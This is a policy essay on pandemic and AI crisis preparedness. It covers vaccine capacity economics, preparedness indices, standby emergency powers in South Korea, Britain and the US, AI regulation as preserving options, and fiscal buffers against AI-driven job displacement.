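*Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* (Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues, 2021) estimated that factories able to make three billion vaccine courses a year were worth $17.4 trillion to the world, or more than $5,800 a course. Governments were paying $6 to $40. Whether to buy more depends on the value of additional capacity rather than this average. The paper estimated that another billion courses of yearly capacity would finish vaccinating the world more than four months sooner and be worth $576 to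 $989 a course, at least 14 times the highest price governments were paying.

These benefits are modelled, and several of the economists had been urging governments to invest more, but the margin is wide enough that even a large error would not erase it. The benefits come only from contracts that add capacity. If a rich country orders doses that a factory would have made anyway, it gets its own doses sooner and leaves other countries waiting. Tacheva and colleagues, who also examined the advance purchase scheme for poorer countries, are sceptical of its claims to success.

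| Preparation | What governments paid | Did it work? | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US mask stockpile | Part of about $600 million a year | Delivery worked, but few masks were left | Yes, for the masks it had |
| Emergent's factory | $330 million in the pandemic, plus earlier support | About a quarter of doses usable | Partly |
| World Bank insurance | About $25 million a year on the bonds, plus the swaps | Paid as its rules required | No, about 17 weeks after the outbreak was reported |
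| mRNA and coronavirus research | $337 million over 35 years | Yes | Yes |
| Advance purchase of vaccines | $6 to $40 a course | For several of the vaccines | Yes, mainly for rich countries |

### Did better-prepared countries do better?

The Global Health Security Index scores countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. Its first edition, in October 2019, ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second, but both countries then had many Covid-19 deaths.

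In 2020, *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared countries' scores on the index and the evaluation with their Covid-19 deaths per head up to July. The correlations were weak, at 0.31 and 0.37, and in the wrong direction, with countries rated as better prepared having slightly more deaths per head.

Later studies have mostly traced this to differences in how fully countries record deaths. Suppose two countries each lose 1,000 people per million, but the one with the better health system records 90% of its deaths and the other records 30%. The first country's death rate will look three times as high. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* (Markovic, Salom and colleagues, 2022) also points to older populations and earlier epidemics in richer countries.

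*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* compared countries' preparedness scores with their Covid-19 deaths over the first 300 days. A score ten percentage points higher was associated with about 3% more recorded deaths, but with 7% fewer deaths after correcting for incomplete records and 10% fewer after also correcting for age. The margin of error on the last estimate runs from no difference to about 19% fewer deaths. The association was stronger over the first 100 days (16% fewer deaths) and for countries' ability to detect disease.

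Goldschmidt (2022) found in *The Global Health Security Index* that, in the larger EU countries and the UK, the correlation between preparedness scores and deaths was 0.52 early in the pandemic, had disappeared by the end of 2020, and was −0.55 by July 2021. The reversal is hard to interpret because vaccines arrived in between. Preparedness may have helped countries vaccinate, or the high scorers may have been richer.

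A 2022 *Lancet* study of 177 countries found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and infection rates, and found that people's trust in government and in each other mattered more. Preparedness probably helped somewhat, but much less than its advocates expected. The scores gave credit for plans and institutions, and Britain's 2011 pandemic strategy would have counted as a plan.

### Hospitals and public health in ordinary years

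Ordinary health spending is the usual no-regret alternative to special preparations. Hallett found that Britain entered the pandemic with high rates of heart disease, diabetes and obesity, which made the virus more dangerous, and with health and care services running close to or beyond capacity. Reducing heart disease is worth doing even if no pandemic comes. To pass the strict test, though, a prevention programme must also be better than other uses of the money, and some would not be.

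Spare hospital beds are an option with a premium, though people often call them basic investment. They provide room for a surge but go unused in a normal year, so a hospital manager with a tight budget will fill or close them. Beds that are full every week are useful in all scenarios but provide no room for a surge.

The stronger case for ordinary capacity is that staff can repurpose it. In March 2020, British researchers began the RECOVERY trial, which used National Health Service staff and an existing research network to test treatments on ordinary patients. By June they had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. Hallett wants governments to commission more "hibernated" studies, designed in advance and ready to adapt to the next outbreak.

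The flu vaccine plant and the clinical research network kept working because they were used regularly. Without regular use, the masks spoiled and Emergent was left with untrained staff. But regular use was not enough, since busy hospitals had no spare capacity and the flu vaccine plant could not help against a coronavirus. General capacity also did better on the whole than capacity built for a single threat, with South Korea as the main exception. Five or six cases are too few to show how much regular use and generality each contributed, and the mRNA work had both, since it was useful for many purposes and a large team never stopped working on it.

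### What has happened since 2021

The US government has cut some of its funding for mRNA vaccine development, the option that worked best. In May 2025, HHS cancelled awards to Moderna for a bird flu vaccine, and in August it announced that it would wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, argued that mRNA vaccines protect poorly against infections of the upper airways and said that HHS would fund other types of vaccine.

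In 2020, mRNA vaccines were valuable because companies could make them quickly and because they protected against severe illness. Their protection against infection fades within months, so there are fair reasons to want better vaccines.

Castillo and colleagues estimate that finishing vaccination four months sooner was worth at least $576 billion to the world. On that rough basis, the $500 million saved would have broken even if spending it had about one chance in a thousand of producing a similar gain. If the United States counted only its own benefit, and that were a tenth of the total, the projects would need about one chance in a hundred. It is hard to believe their chance was lower. The damage is limited because companies still make mRNA vaccines commercially, so the factories and skills do not depend entirely on the government.

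International funding for pandemic preparedness has grown slowly. The World Bank and the World Health Organization estimate that poorer countries need $10.5 billion more in aid for it each year. The Pandemic Fund, the main new source, had raised $1.85 billion in total when Tacheva and colleagues wrote.

### Applying the distinction to AI

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) start from Britain's mistake of preparing mainly for an influenza pandemic. They argue that governments should stop ranking AI risks by likelihood, which nobody can estimate, and instead ask which abilities they would need across many possible crises. Armed forces have planned this way for decades.

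They consider four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, seizure of power with its help, biological attack and cyberattack. Within each, they vary three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intends the harm, to get eight combinations. They then list 65 government capabilities, each made of an action and a target, such as cutting off the deployment of an AI model. For every scenario, a rater judges:

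- whether the capability would be applicable
- whether a competent government could field it without preparation
- whether anything could substitute for it
- how effective it would be, from 1 to 3
- how much harm it would do to others, from 1 to 3

The no-regret rule gives a capability a point for each scenario where it applies, is at least moderately effective (scores 2 or more) and does not cause severe harm (scores 2 or less). The insurance rule gives a point only where the crisis is globally catastrophic or worse, the capability is at least moderately effective and nothing can replace it. The no-regret rule therefore favours general capacity, such as public health laboratories, while the insurance rule favours things like smallpox vaccine.

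In a pilot covering 13 of the 65 capabilities, mobilising institutions and joint action with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. When Mengesha and colleagues counted only capabilities that could stop a crisis outright, mobilising institutions scored in 4% of scenarios and cutting off AI deployment scored in 32%. The power to contain computing, models, deployment and infrastructure was the only family of capabilities needed in the most extreme scenarios but not in the less extreme ones.

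Some of the loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities at once. If each capability independently worked 90% of the time, all 12 would work together only 28% of the time. Emergent had the same problem on a smaller scale, since a working vaccine design did not help while its factory was dirty.

The method has serious gaps. The researchers rated the scenarios themselves, at most twice each, and describe the results as illustrative. Their "no-regret" test is weaker than the strict one because it counts the scenarios in which a capability helps but does not compare the benefit with the cost. A stockpile of 3.5 billion masks might score very well on it. The method also gives no guidance on when to start spending on a capability. None of the four crises is economic, but an official could apply the same exercise to displacement, and might find that a fast way of paying households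 is also useful in a recession, a flood and an epidemic.

Mengesha and colleagues recommend beginning by naming the institution that would lead in each type of crisis, which is inexpensive. The United States had designated HHS as the lead for epidemics, and states knew which officials to call. On 19 March 2020 the White House handed the response to the Federal Emergency Management Agency, and communication between the states and the stockpile broke down.

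## Should governments pass standby powers before they need them?

An agency that leads the response to a crisis also needs legal permission to act. A legislature can grant it in advance as a standby authority, officials can keep a draft bill ready, or the legislature can wait and write the law during the crisis. Governments tried all three approaches during the pandemic.

### Two clauses in South Korea

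When MERS reached South Korea in May 2015, regulators had no fast way to approve a new test. Hospitals had to use kits meant for research, and officials lost time working out which were accurate enough. MERS was not on the legal list of infectious diseases when doctors confirmed the first cases, according to *Infectious disease-related laws*. The outbreak infected 186 people and killed 36 of them.

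Afterwards the government added two clauses to the regulations under its Medical Device Act. In a public health emergency, the head of the disease control agency can now ask the drug regulator to exempt a test from the usual examination (Kim 2022, *Biodefense and emergency use authorization*).

Officials first used the clauses in 2016, for Zika virus, and took about 60 days to approve tests and bring in private laboratories, compared with 10 days for Covid-19. They invited test makers to apply on 28 January 2020, eight days after the country's first Covid-19 case, and approved the first test on 4 February. By 7 February, 47 medical institutions were using the approved tests, and national capacity rose from 2,000 tests a day to 20,000. Park, Kim and Lee (2025), in *Optimal Timing for Expanding Diagnostic Laboratories, South Korea*, credit the faster response to the Zika experience, because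 officials could reuse the procedures for a test that worked on the same principle.

Park and colleagues work for the agency they praise, and the clauses were not the only change. In 2016 the government also more than doubled its infectious disease budget, to $135 million, and spent about half of it on research (Lee 2020, *Steering the Private Sector in COVID-19 Diagnostic Test Kit Development*). South Korea already had companies that could make the tests.

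A comparison with the United States suggests that these other things mattered a lot. Congress passed an emergency authorisation law in 2004, more than a decade before South Korea did, and regulators in both countries authorised their first Covid-19 test on the same day. But by 25 February the United States had tested 425 cases and South Korea more than 35,000. Kim argues that this happened because Congress wrote its law after the anthrax letters of 2001, to get drugs and vaccines to people after an attack, and officials then built their plans around treatment.

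South Korea wrote its standby clauses after the MERS outbreak, which spread through hospitals, so they cover devices such as test kits but not vaccines. Kim notes that the country was slower than the United States to authorise Covid-19 vaccines. Each country had a standby power that suited its last emergency. South Korea's legislature also had to amend three laws on 26 February 2020, although *Effective Control of COVID-19 in South Korea* attributes the speed of those changes to the country's experience with MERS.

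### A draft bill in Britain

British officials had a draft emergency law for an influenza pandemic before Britain confirmed its first case of Covid-19. One version, the *Pandemic Influenza (Emergency) Bill* (2020), is dated 21 January. *Covid-19* (Hammond and Sweeney, 2020), an internal government briefing from March, describes how departments turned the draft into a coronavirus bill. Ministers introduced it on 19 March and it became law on 25 March, according to the Health Foundation's *Coronavirus Act 2020*.

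The preparation saved time. For example, the bill suspended pension rules that discouraged retired health staff from returning to work. Ministers could have changed those rules by regulation, but that would have required a public consultation, which officials did not expect to finish in time.

A draft bill takes only some lawyers' time to prepare, and it gives ministers no new powers until Parliament votes. But Parliament then has to vote during the emergency, when it has little time for debate. It passed the Coronavirus Act in three sitting days, and the chair of the MPs' committee that later reviewed the Act complained that they never properly debated its contents, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Parliament was not given enough of a say on Coronavirus Act*. The powers had been drafted in advance, but Hammond and Sweeney had expected to settle some of the safeguards in talks with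 the other parties.

An independent commission convened by the Bingham Centre, a London institute that studies the rule of law, concluded that governments should rely mainly on framework laws that legislators design and pass outside an emergency. Britain had such a law when the pandemic began, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which sets strict conditions and short time limits. Moosavian and other legal scholars judged it the most suitable law for the pandemic and the least used. Ministers may have avoided it partly because of its limits. If so, its strict safeguards led them to use a law with weaker ones. The UK government has agreed to review the Act by March 2027 and will consider whether to adjust those limits for pandemics.

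### Ordering ventilators in the United States

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets US agencies pay companies to expand production and require them to put government contracts ahead of other customers. In March 2020, President Trump kept saying he had "invoked" it, but Good Morning America reported that his administration did not appear to have used it. The Department of Health and Human Services placed its first priority order of the pandemic on 8 April. It was a $489 million contract with General Motors for ventilators, with 6,132 due by June and 30,000 by August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act (DPA) and the COVID-19 Pandemic*.

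The orders then worked fairly well. Officials told GAO, the audit office of Congress, that by September companies had delivered 166.5 million respirators and nearly all of the roughly 181,000 ventilators on priority contracts. Companies would have delivered some of these without the orders, but the totals do not show how many.

The Defense Production Act was 70 years old, but HHS had little experience using it, while the Defense Department had used it for decades. By December 2021 HHS had set up offices to manage its powers under the Act but still had no plan for using them next time, according to GAO's *Agencies Are Taking Steps to Improve Future Use of Defense Production Act* (2021). In 2025 GAO found that the agency coordinating the Act had not collected and shared the Defense Department's lessons. Korean officials took 50 days longer the first time they used their clauses than the second,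 so an agency that first uses a power during a crisis should expect to be slow.

### Powers that were misused or outlasted the emergency

The Crown Prosecution Service's *Coronavirus review findings, March-August 2021* reports that the charge was wrong in all 295 prosecutions finished under Britain's Coronavirus Act up to August 2021. Under separate public health regulations, where the service reviewed only contested cases, 445 of 2,098 charges were wrong, about a fifth. Police brought most of the charges. They were probably confused more than malicious, since they had only days to learn a long new law, but hundreds of people still faced charges that did not apply to them.

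Expiry dates worked better, and most of the Coronavirus Act's temporary powers lapsed after two years, in March 2022. But the UK government's *13th Coronavirus Act report* (2022) lists some provisions as permanent, so Parliament would need to pass another law to remove them. Ministers also extended a temporary rule that spared coroners from calling a jury for suspected Covid-19 deaths, and Parliament then copied it into permanent law, according to the UK government's *14th Coronavirus Act report* (2022). Parliament acted openly, and the rule may well be sensible, but this is a common way for emergency powers to outlast an emergency, because officials get used to them.

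MPs could also vote on the Act every six months, but only to keep or reject all of it. *MPs give verdict on Covid laws* (New Law Journal, 2022) reports that a committee criticised these "take it or leave it" votes. To reject one police power, an MP would have had to reject help for hospitals too. Separate votes on each power would have been a better check.

Britain's Covid inquiry recommended that legislators normally approve emergency regulations before they take effect. Where ministers have to act first, it said the regulations should expire, typically within two months. It also recommended that ministers report every two months on how they use emergency powers. The government replied that such safeguards can be useful but that it would choose them case by case, which leaves ministers in the next emergency to propose the limits on their own powers.

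A legislature can pass powers that relax rules early with few worries, but powers to compel need narrow wording and an expiry date from the start. South Korea's clauses let willing companies sell tests sooner, so the main danger was a bad test, and officials checked the companies' tests against their own. Britain's wrong charges came from powers to compel.

### Does not legislating keep options open?

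People with very different goals for AI policy all appeal to flexibility. In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025) of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that the government preserves its options by not passing AI laws. He compares a regulator to a company with a real option, because it can act now or hold its authority in reserve until it knows more. He adds that plenty of law already applies to AI, including consumer protection, product recalls and more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents.

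A legislature that waits may lose its option to act. The widget company could build its factory whenever it liked, but Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023 and might not pass the right one in time. Waiting is also useful only if somebody learns something in the meantime. Rinehart writes that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks, which seems to support requiring AI developers to report what they find.

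His best reply is that laws are as hard to repeal as they are to pass. Congress regulated home taping in 1992, and the personal computer soon made most of that law obsolete. This is a good reason not to write detailed rules for a fast-changing technology, but a weaker reason to reject a law that expires or only requires companies to provide information. Gibson and Tang, of the Harvard Kennedy School, also treat AI regulation as a real option, but one the government can exercise early and then expand, revise or abandon. They would err on the side of caution because the harm could be so large.

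Existing law is also a poor fallback for displaced workers, given how late the Extended Benefits programme can start.

### Paying for the ability to regulate

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, also want to avoid regulating too early, but they think the government has to spend heavily now to be able to regulate well later. They assume a real possibility that AI as important as the Industrial Revolution will arrive within ten years, and that building competent institutions takes years. They propose:

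- reporting rules for AI developers, and later audits
- protection for whistleblowers
- government testing of advanced models
- better pay and faster hiring for technical experts
- legal definitions that an agency can update

They call the approach "radical" because they would spend an almost unlimited amount on it. Even if a given measure had a 95% chance of wasting the money, they argue, a 5% chance of helping would justify the cost a thousand times over.

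That claim depends on the size of the benefits, for which Winter and Bullock give no figure. A measure with a 5% chance of success is worthwhile only if success brings benefits of more than 20 times its cost, so a $100 million office would have to deliver over $2 billion when it works. This is easy to believe if the office prevents a catastrophe, but much harder if it only makes officials slightly better informed, and Winter and Bullock count any "positive impact" as success. The argument also doesn't help governments choose between measures, since almost any measure passes if the stakes are high enough. Supporters of strict licensing, which Winter and Bullock oppose, could use it too. Winter and Bullock would answer that their own measures use almost nothing except public money, while licensing could also deprive society of the benefits of AI.

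The more serious worry is that regulators will misuse new powers. Winter and Bullock reply that elected politicians can oversee the regulators, and that information and staff are hard to abuse. They deliberately leave out wider emergency powers like those in the Defense Production Act. They say the US Department of War abused such powers when it used measures meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish Anthropic over a contract negotiation. They concede that a government might need the same powers in a genuine emergency.

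This is a sensible choice, but a government that followed the plan might know exactly what was going wrong and still have to ask Congress for the power to stop it. Publishing a draft bill would fill part of that gap without giving anyone the power early.

### Two fragile powers

Under President Biden, the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring developers of the most advanced AI to report their safety test results and how they protect their models from theft. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. None of the companies the rule would have covered objected to the basic idea, though some wanted changes to the details.

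But the rule relied on the Defense Production Act and an executive order, and some conservatives thought this misused the Act. When President Trump revoked the order, the government dropped the rule. A new president can end a power that depends on an executive order, even if it costs little.

Statutes, by contrast, can be hard to update. SB 1047, an AI safety bill that California's legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model, and the final training run of its base model had apparently cost less than $6 million. The full cost was higher because that figure leaves out earlier experiments, but the threshold would probably still have missed an important model within months, and changing it would have taken another bill.

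Winter and Bullock would let an agency set and update such thresholds. Earlier versions of SB 1047 did something similar. Legislators probably added the dollar figure to reassure small companies that the law would never apply to them. Companies cannot rely on a threshold that regulators can easily move.

Legislation can also remove options. In 2025 Congress considered stopping states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure from a larger bill. Winter and Bullock opposed the measure because there was no federal law to replace the state ones.

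### When preserving options is not enough

In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that measures that preserve options "are not enough". He had supported such measures for years, including transparency laws, limits on chip exports and better data on AI's effects on jobs, while few politicians would do more and nobody knew what form the risks would take. He thinks this changed when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model showed that advanced AI is a real threat to computer security.

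Amodei now wants mandatory outside testing of powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that makes the others worse. Under his proposal, the government could block a model that failed, as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. This fits the economics of options, in which waiting loses its value once uncertainty is resolved.

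Amodei himself provides some of the best evidence against binding rules. He writes that the requirements that matter little on a fixed safety list are likely to take up 95% of the compliance effort, while the list misses some of the biggest risks. He says this has happened with Anthropic's own voluntary rules, and a company's rules are much quicker to rewrite than a law. He would therefore limit the law to four risks that he thinks are now clear enough. But his proposal would apply only to models above a threshold of computing power. Winter and Bullock expect fixed thresholds of that kind to go out of date quickly, so someone would need the authority to change this one.

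Amodei's evidence is also about hacking rather than jobs. Mythos Preview is a reason to regulate dangerous models, but it is not evidence about whether AI will cause mass unemployment. For workers, Amodei recommends better data, wage insurance, incentives for companies to keep staff, and long-term income support if the demand for labour falls permanently. He would readily accept the inefficiency of the job-protecting measures because he thinks growth from AI will probably offset it. But in Anthropic's modest scenario, if retention credits wasted money, there would be little extra growth to cover the loss. The argument for moving past preparation is therefore much weaker for jobs than for computer security.

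### What unused powers cost companies

Rinehart concedes that the government's option to regulate creates uncertainty for companies. He thinks this is partly why large technology companies sometimes ask for federal rules, since one clear law is cheaper to deal with than lawsuits and a different law in every state.

Reyes (2026), in *Uncertainty*, measured uncertainty about AI in general from newspaper articles and studied what happened to the US economy after sudden increases. Hourly wages fell by about 0.1% and stayed lower, while hours worked fell by nearly 0.2% and recovered after about ten months. Employment hardly changed. Reyes suggests that the threat of automation weakened workers' bargaining position. He does not think companies were mainly postponing investment, which is the usual worry about uncertain rules. The events he studied include regulation, new models and market shocks,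 so his results cannot show what a standby law would do.

A standby law may make companies nervous, but without one, Congress could still pass something in a panic. Standby powers probably harm companies less if they are specific. Suppose an AI company thinks an improvised tax could take up to 10% of its revenue. A standby law that capped the tax at 2% would make planning easier, while one that let an official take any "necessary measures" would make it harder.

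Companies may also react before a power takes effect. If they know that layoff limits will begin when unemployment reaches 10%, they have a reason to lay people off at 9%, and the law would then bring on the crisis it was meant to soften. Legislators could reduce this risk by counting layoffs from the previous year towards each company's limit.

### What standby economic powers might contain

Longer unemployment benefits are the easiest standby power to prepare. Anthropic wants extensions of unemployment insurance to start automatically and uniformly across states. Once unemployment is around 10%, its proposal would add monthly payments for people who have used up their benefits and for new workers who have searched for a job without success. People who took work in understaffed fields such as healthcare or teaching would get more. If joblessness lasted for years, everyone's payments would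 move towards the same amount, because basing them on past salaries becomes harder to justify.

Congress could settle all of this in advance. These powers give people money and don't force anyone to do anything, so the main risks are fraud and overspending, and the safeguards should differ from those for coercive powers. A two-month expiry date makes sense for a power to detain people, but a benefit that expires while unemployment is still high hurts the people it was meant to protect. It would be better to end the benefit when conditions improve, with regular reports to Congress.

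Temporary levies are harder to design in advance. Anthropic mentions possible taxes on AI use, measured by computing power, revenue or tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), but says it is not ready to recommend one. A fixed charge per token could go out of date as fast as SB 1047's threshold. A levy of $1 per million tokens is a 10% tax when a million tokens cost $10, but a 100% tax if the price falls to $1. A levy set as a percentage of revenue avoids this but misses companies that run AI only for their own use.

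An automatic levy could also start in an ordinary recession unrelated to AI. Anthropic regards borrowing as the normal way to pay for support when unemployment rises suddenly, but thinks lasting displacement needs lasting sources of revenue. Congress could now start collecting the information a levy would need and draft the rules, but require a separate vote to activate the levy.

The most drastic idea is to control how fast companies replace people. Anthropic says that at about 10% unemployment it would support regulations and incentives that manage the pace of displacement. These measures would have to apply to every company, because a company that slowed down alone would lose business to its rivals. The framework does not describe the rules.

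Suppose a company wants to replace 300 workers with AI at once, but the law allows only 100 a year, starting immediately. A hundred people lose their jobs now, a hundred in a year and a hundred in two years, so on average their jobs last a year longer. At $70,000 a year each, the company pays an extra $21 million in wages, but saves what the AI would have cost during the delay. The delay gives workers time to look for new jobs while they still have a salary, which is useful if other employers are hiring.

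A rule limiting layoffs caused by AI would not bind foreign competitors, and a new company with no staff to lay off could undercut existing ones. Officials would also have to decide which layoffs AI caused, or else limit all of them, and a government could exempt companies it liked. Because these powers to compel are untested, Congress should not give them to a president in advance. A published draft would be safer, as long as legislators, employers and unions argued about its limits while unemployment was still low. British officials had a draft too, but Parliament had only three days to debate it.

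## Do fiscal buffers give governments room to respond?

A law that lengthens unemployment benefits in a crisis is useless if the government cannot pay for them. A government has a fiscal buffer if it has enough savings, or low enough debt, to spend heavily in a crisis. Low debt is the simplest buffer, because lenders will then readily lend more. A rainy-day fund is an account a government may draw on only when its revenue falls or an emergency strikes. A sovereign wealth fund invests in shares and other assets for the long term and often pays out a small part of its value each year.

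The cost of a fiscal buffer is the benefit the money could have brought if used another way. In a hypothetical example, a government has $100 billion to spare. It can pay down debt that costs 4% a year, or repair bridges that bring society a return of 7%. Paying down the debt forgoes $3 billion a year, or about $30 billion over a decade.

Suppose a crisis comes at the end of that decade, and lower debt makes the government willing to borrow $100 billion for emergency support, which averts $150 billion of harm. The net gain is $50 billion, so saving beats repairing bridges if the chance of the crisis is above 60%. But if the government would have borrowed the $100 billion anyway, the buffer adds nothing and repairing the bridges was the better choice. The case for saving therefore depends on whether debt changes what governments do in a crisis.

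### Debt and the aftermath of financial crises

*Fiscal Space and the Aftermath of Financial Crises* (Romer and Romer, 2019) covers 30 OECD countries between 1980 and 2017. The Romers read the OECD's twice-yearly reports on each economy and scored how much trouble its banks had in lending, from 0 (none) to 15 (chaos and paralysis). They found 22 serious crises, defined as a score of 7 or more. They then estimated how GDP moved over the five years after a crisis, and how much this depended on government debt at the end of the year before it.

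After a serious crisis, GDP typically fell by about 7% in a country with debt of around 95% of GDP, and by less than 1% in one with debt of around 25%. The estimate assumes that the loss rises linearly with debt, by roughly 0.9% of GDP for every ten percentage points of debt-to-GDP. Excluding the automatic effects of a recession, low-debt countries loosened their budgets by 2–3% of GDP, while high-debt countries tightened theirs by more than 3%.

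These figures probably overstate the effect of the crises themselves, because a shrinking economy also damages banks. For that reason, the Romers treat their estimate of the average fall in GDP as an upper limit. Including Greece, whose economy suffered an extreme collapse after 2009, strengthens the results somewhat, but the pattern holds without it. South Korea had low debt in 1997 and cut spending anyway, while the United States had fairly high debt in 2007 and spent heavily.

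Room to cut interest rates also seems to matter. The Romers' earlier study, *Why Some Times Are Different*, covered 24 advanced economies since 1967, according to NBER's *In a Financial Crisis, Room to Maneuver Is Worth a Lot*. The study found that after a financial crisis, output fell by less than 1% where the government had low debt and the central bank could still cut rates, and by almost 10% where neither was true.

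Lenders' refusal to lend to indebted governments seems to explain only part of the pattern. When the Romers controlled for interest rates, credit ratings and international bailouts, the link with debt weakened only slightly. They also read the Economist Intelligence Unit's reports on each country for four years after its crisis. Lenders forced Spain and Italy to cut spending after 2008, but Britain and Austria cut mainly because their politicians thought they should. In roughly half the cases of austerity, policymakers' ideas mattered more than their access to lenders.

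A buffer therefore works partly by reassuring politicians, and some will still refuse to spend after years of saving. Equitable Growth's *Perceived fiscal space and the case for automatic stabilizers* argues for benefits and taxes that adjust in a downturn without a new vote, so that the response depends less on politicians' willingness to act. This evidence suggests that low debt and a standby benefit law are more useful together than separately.

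### Covid-19 broke the pattern

Many highly indebted countries borrowed heavily in 2020. The table compares government debt before the pandemic with the extra spending and tax cuts that the International Monetary Fund counted through autumn 2021. It leaves out loans and guarantees, which were also very large in Japan and Italy.

| Country | Debt in 2019 (% of GDP, approximate) | Extra spending and tax cuts (% of GDP, approximate) |
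|---|---|---|
| Japan | 236 | 17 |
| Italy | 134 | 11 |
| United States | 108 | 25 |
| United Kingdom | 85 | 19 |
| Germany | 59 | 15 |
| South Korea | 42 | 6 |

Six countries are too few to prove much, and South Korea needed less support because it controlled the virus early. Still, high debt did not stop Japan or the United States from spending heavily. Lenders cared much more about which country was borrowing than about how much it already owed. The poorest countries spent far less relative to GDP than rich ones, even though many had lower debt.

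Conditions in 2020 were unusually favorable for government borrowing. Central banks held interest rates near zero and bought government bonds, and the European Union suspended its debt rules. A government facing worker displacement in 2028 might have neither advantage. Lenders can also change their minds quickly. In September 2022, British ministers announced large tax cuts without saying how they would pay for them. Long-term interest rates jumped within days, the Bank of England stepped in to buy bonds, and the government dropped most of the plan within weeks.

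### Rainy-day funds in American states

Savings matter more to American states than to the federal government, because almost every state has to balance its operating budget. When a recession reduces revenue, a state without savings has to raise taxes or cut services. State and local governments shed more than half a million jobs in the years after 2008.

The economists Russell Sobel and Randall Holcombe studied how well US states coped with the recession of 1990–91. They found that merely having a rainy-day fund made little difference, but states whose laws required regular deposits had less trouble.

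The pandemic was a poor test of these funds because Congress sent states far more than they had saved. States had saved a record of about $75 billion by 2019, and one 2021 law alone gave them $195 billion. A state that had saved nothing also got help, which gives every state a reason to save less next time.

Each state has a separate buffer for unemployment benefits, a trust fund financed by a tax on employers. California's fund ran out of money in 2020, and the state borrowed about $20 billion from the federal government. The loan kept benefits going, but California still owed about as much five years later, and federal law raises the payroll tax on its employers every year until the state repays. If AI displaced many workers now, California would start with a debt instead of a buffer, and its employers' payroll tax would be rising when the state wanted to encourage hiring.

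### How displacement could shrink the tax base

Most governments raise their revenue mainly from taxes on people's pay. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) warn in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that AI could erode this revenue just as the need for support grows. They show that the most a government can collect from taxes on labour, as a share of GDP, approaches zero as capital's share of income approaches 100%. Anton Korinek also worked on Anthropic's scenarios, so this warning is not independent of the one in those scenarios.

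The table shows the problem on a smaller scale. It applies invented tax rates of 30% on labour income and 15% on capital income to Anthropic's scenarios, and adds a case in which AI replaces workers without raising output much.

| | Labour's share of income | GDP (no AI = 100) | Revenue, % of GDP | Revenue (no-AI GDP = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 60.0% | 100.0 | 24.0% | 24.0 |
| Substantial | 56.1% | 108.3 | 23.4% | 25.4 |
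| Extreme | 45.2% | 132.4 | 21.8% | 28.8 |
| Displacement, little growth | 50.0% | 102.0 | 22.5% | 23.0 |

Revenue falls as a share of GDP in every AI scenario, but the amount of money falls only in the last one. In the extreme scenario the government collects 4.8 more than it would without AI, but the transfer needed to protect cognitive workers, at 9% of the larger GDP, costs about 11.9. The remaining 7 or so has to come from new taxes, cuts elsewhere or borrowing. A buffer as big as a year's GDP would cover that gap for about 14 years, and no large country has one. Savings can pay for a temporary shock or give the government time to change the tax system, but they cannot replace a permanent source of revenue.

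The table also assumes that taxes on capital arrive promptly. In practice, people pay tax on share price gains only when they sell, and US companies can immediately deduct the cost of much new equipment. The revenue from an AI boom could therefore arrive years after the layoffs.

In *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, Long (2026) argues that these fears are overstated and that policymakers should not redesign taxes on the assumption that labour income will decline. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that generally favours rapid adoption of technology, published the article. Its advice is reasonable for changes that are hard to reverse, but less persuasive as a case against preparing for a decline, because labour's share of US income is already at a record low.

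For an economy in which labour matters much less, Korinek and Lockwood recommend relying mainly on consumption taxes. They would tax AI services only when sold to final customers. Taxing an input, such as a law firm's use of AI, raises costs for the firm, then for its business clients, and so on down the chain. A value-added tax avoids this by refunding the tax that businesses pay on their purchases. The United States is the only OECD country without one, and setting it up would take years. Drafting the law and building the collection system now would give Congress the option of adopting the tax quickly, although many Americans would suspect, with some reason, that a Congress able to collect it would soon do so.

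### If AI investment collapses

A government also needs room to borrow in case AI disappoints. On 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq, a share index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5%, and The Next Web reported that it was about 12% below its October record. Reuters linked the fall to worries about how companies would finance AI spending and what they would earn from it. Falling share prices do not by themselves mean a recession, but data-centre construction has supported US growth. If it stopped, builders would lose their jobs and shareholders would spend less.

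Tax revenue would fall too. After the dot-com collapse, federal income tax receipts dropped from about $1 trillion in 2000 to about $800 billion in 2003, partly because Congress also cut taxes.

The United States would enter either kind of crisis with high debt. In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office projected that federal debt held by the public would rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 120% in 2036, past the record of 106% set just after the Second World War. The Romers use a broader measure of debt, which puts the United States further above their high-debt case of 95%. The dollar's role in world finance gives Washington more room than most governments have, though nobody knows how much more.

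Very fast growth would ease the debt problem. If GDP rose 32% above its expected path, as in the extreme scenario, a debt of 105% of GDP would shrink to 79% without any repayment. Higher interest rates could offset some of that gain, since companies would compete to borrow for investment. Low debt is therefore likely to be most useful in a recession after an AI crash, or if companies replace workers without raising output much.

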